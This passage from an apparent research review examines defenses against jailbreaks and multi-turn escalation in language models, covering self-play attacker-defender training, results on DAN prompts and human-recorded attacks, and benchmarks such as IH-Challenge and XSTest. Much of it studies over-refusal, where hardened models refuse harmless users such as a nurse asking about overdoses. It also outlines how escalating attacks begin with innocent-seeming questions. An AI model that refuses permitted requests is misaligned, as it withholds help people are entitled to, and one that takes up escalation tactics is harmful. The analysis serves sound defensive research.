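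Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler version of the game, in which a refusal scores zero. If neither side can improve its average result by changing strategy, the defender must average at least zero, because it could always refuse. If any request led to a score below zero, the attacker could do better by always sending it, which contradicts the assumption. So no request, whether written by a program or a person, gets an unsafe reply. But the proof requires an exact balance between the two sides, which real training only approximates, and a reply counts as safe whenever the scoring model rates it safe.

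An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied by a measure of meaning. The defenders were also substantially more robust than models trained on fixed attack data, and the training cut attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. The main weakness for escalation is that every game consists of one request and one reply. The attacker adapts between rounds of training, but it never has to build on an earlier answer, and the defender never has to notice that a conversation is escalating.

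There is little human evidence for these methods. In tests by He and colleagues, MUSE-D reduced the success rate of the DAN prompts from 32.3% to 14.0%. Ma and colleagues tested the MTSA and MUSE-D training methods on recorded human conversations. The methods removed about 63% and 50% of unsafe replies, respectively, on Qwen, but only 15% and 12% on Llama. Every model was trained on the same pre-generated attacks, so the results don't show how much training against an attacker that keeps changing would add. The closest test with people who adapt is IH-Challenge, whose simulated attacker revised its drafts against the current defender, but its tasks didn't involve escalation.

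### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

Over-refusal is easy to underestimate because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a model that refuses 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations will stop 950 attacks and refuse 49,950 harmless conversations in every million. Harmless users who are refused, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist researching a murder method, may move to a model with fewer safeguards.

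The reward in Liu and colleagues' game shows why hardening pushes a model in this direction. If a share q of the requests is harmful, a defender that refuses everything earns

a + (2q − 1)b

on average, while one that always judges correctly earns a + b. When every request is harmful, q is 1 and the two scores are equal, so the model has no reason to learn the difference. When half are harmless, refusing everything costs it b per round.

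Adding ordinary chat to the training data only partly solves the problem. If the attacks are about poisons and the harmless examples are about recipes and holidays, a model can score perfectly by refusing to discuss poisons. Look-alike conversations cover the same subject as the attacks and follow a similar course but have a harmless purpose, so the model has to learn to tell the two apart. They show the model a wider range of harmless users, but not how human attackers behave.

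Studies that trained on harmless examples resembling attacks generally report a better trade-off. Lu and colleagues' method, which preserves the model's answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, caused far fewer needless refusals than plain circuit breakers. Removing the harmless look-alikes from IH-Challenge made the model much less helpful. Ma and colleagues used harmless conversations that matched the attacks only in length and form, and needless refusals rose on both of their models.

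*MTSA* seems to be an exception. Its harmless training prompts were not designed as look-alikes, yet the false refusal rate on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1% on Zephyr and from 34.0% to 25.2% on Llama 2, although the paper's text describes a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to their own data, the rate barely changed on Llama but rose more than fivefold on Qwen. A defense's effect on false refusals evidently depends on the model and the data as well as the method.

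Some papers don't measure whether their defenses cause unnecessary refusals. He and colleagues say their defense avoids them, but their evidence is that scores on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge held up. A model could refuse every question about medicines or locks and still do well on most of those tests. Yan and colleagues also relied on general ability tests in their main results. Even XSTest consists of single requests, so it can't measure whether a model becomes suspicious ten turns into an innocent conversation.

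Language models can produce look-alikes cheaply, as in self-play and IH-Challenge. But these have the same drawback as simulated attacks, because a model's idea of a worried parent or a chemistry student may differ from the real person. Recordings of real users would be better, but they raise privacy problems, and someone has to decide which users were harmless. The 127 people in the IH-Challenge test attacked a model trained on look-alikes. No comparable group attacked a version trained without them, so their effect on resistance to human attackers remains unmeasured.

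Better data also can't separate conversations that are still identical. Let p be the probability that a user is malicious, given the conversation so far. Refusing makes sense only if

p × H > (1 − p) × B,

where H is the harm that a refusal would prevent and B is the benefit that a harmless user would lose. An attacker's opening questions may be exactly what a student would ask, and p is then the same for both. The model has to answer both and watch for the point at which they diverge. Developers could teach this with pairs of conversations that share an opening, for example by taking a recorded human attack and paying someone to continue its first half innocently. Writing the innocent half takes no skill at jailbreaking, so it should cost far less than the attack did.
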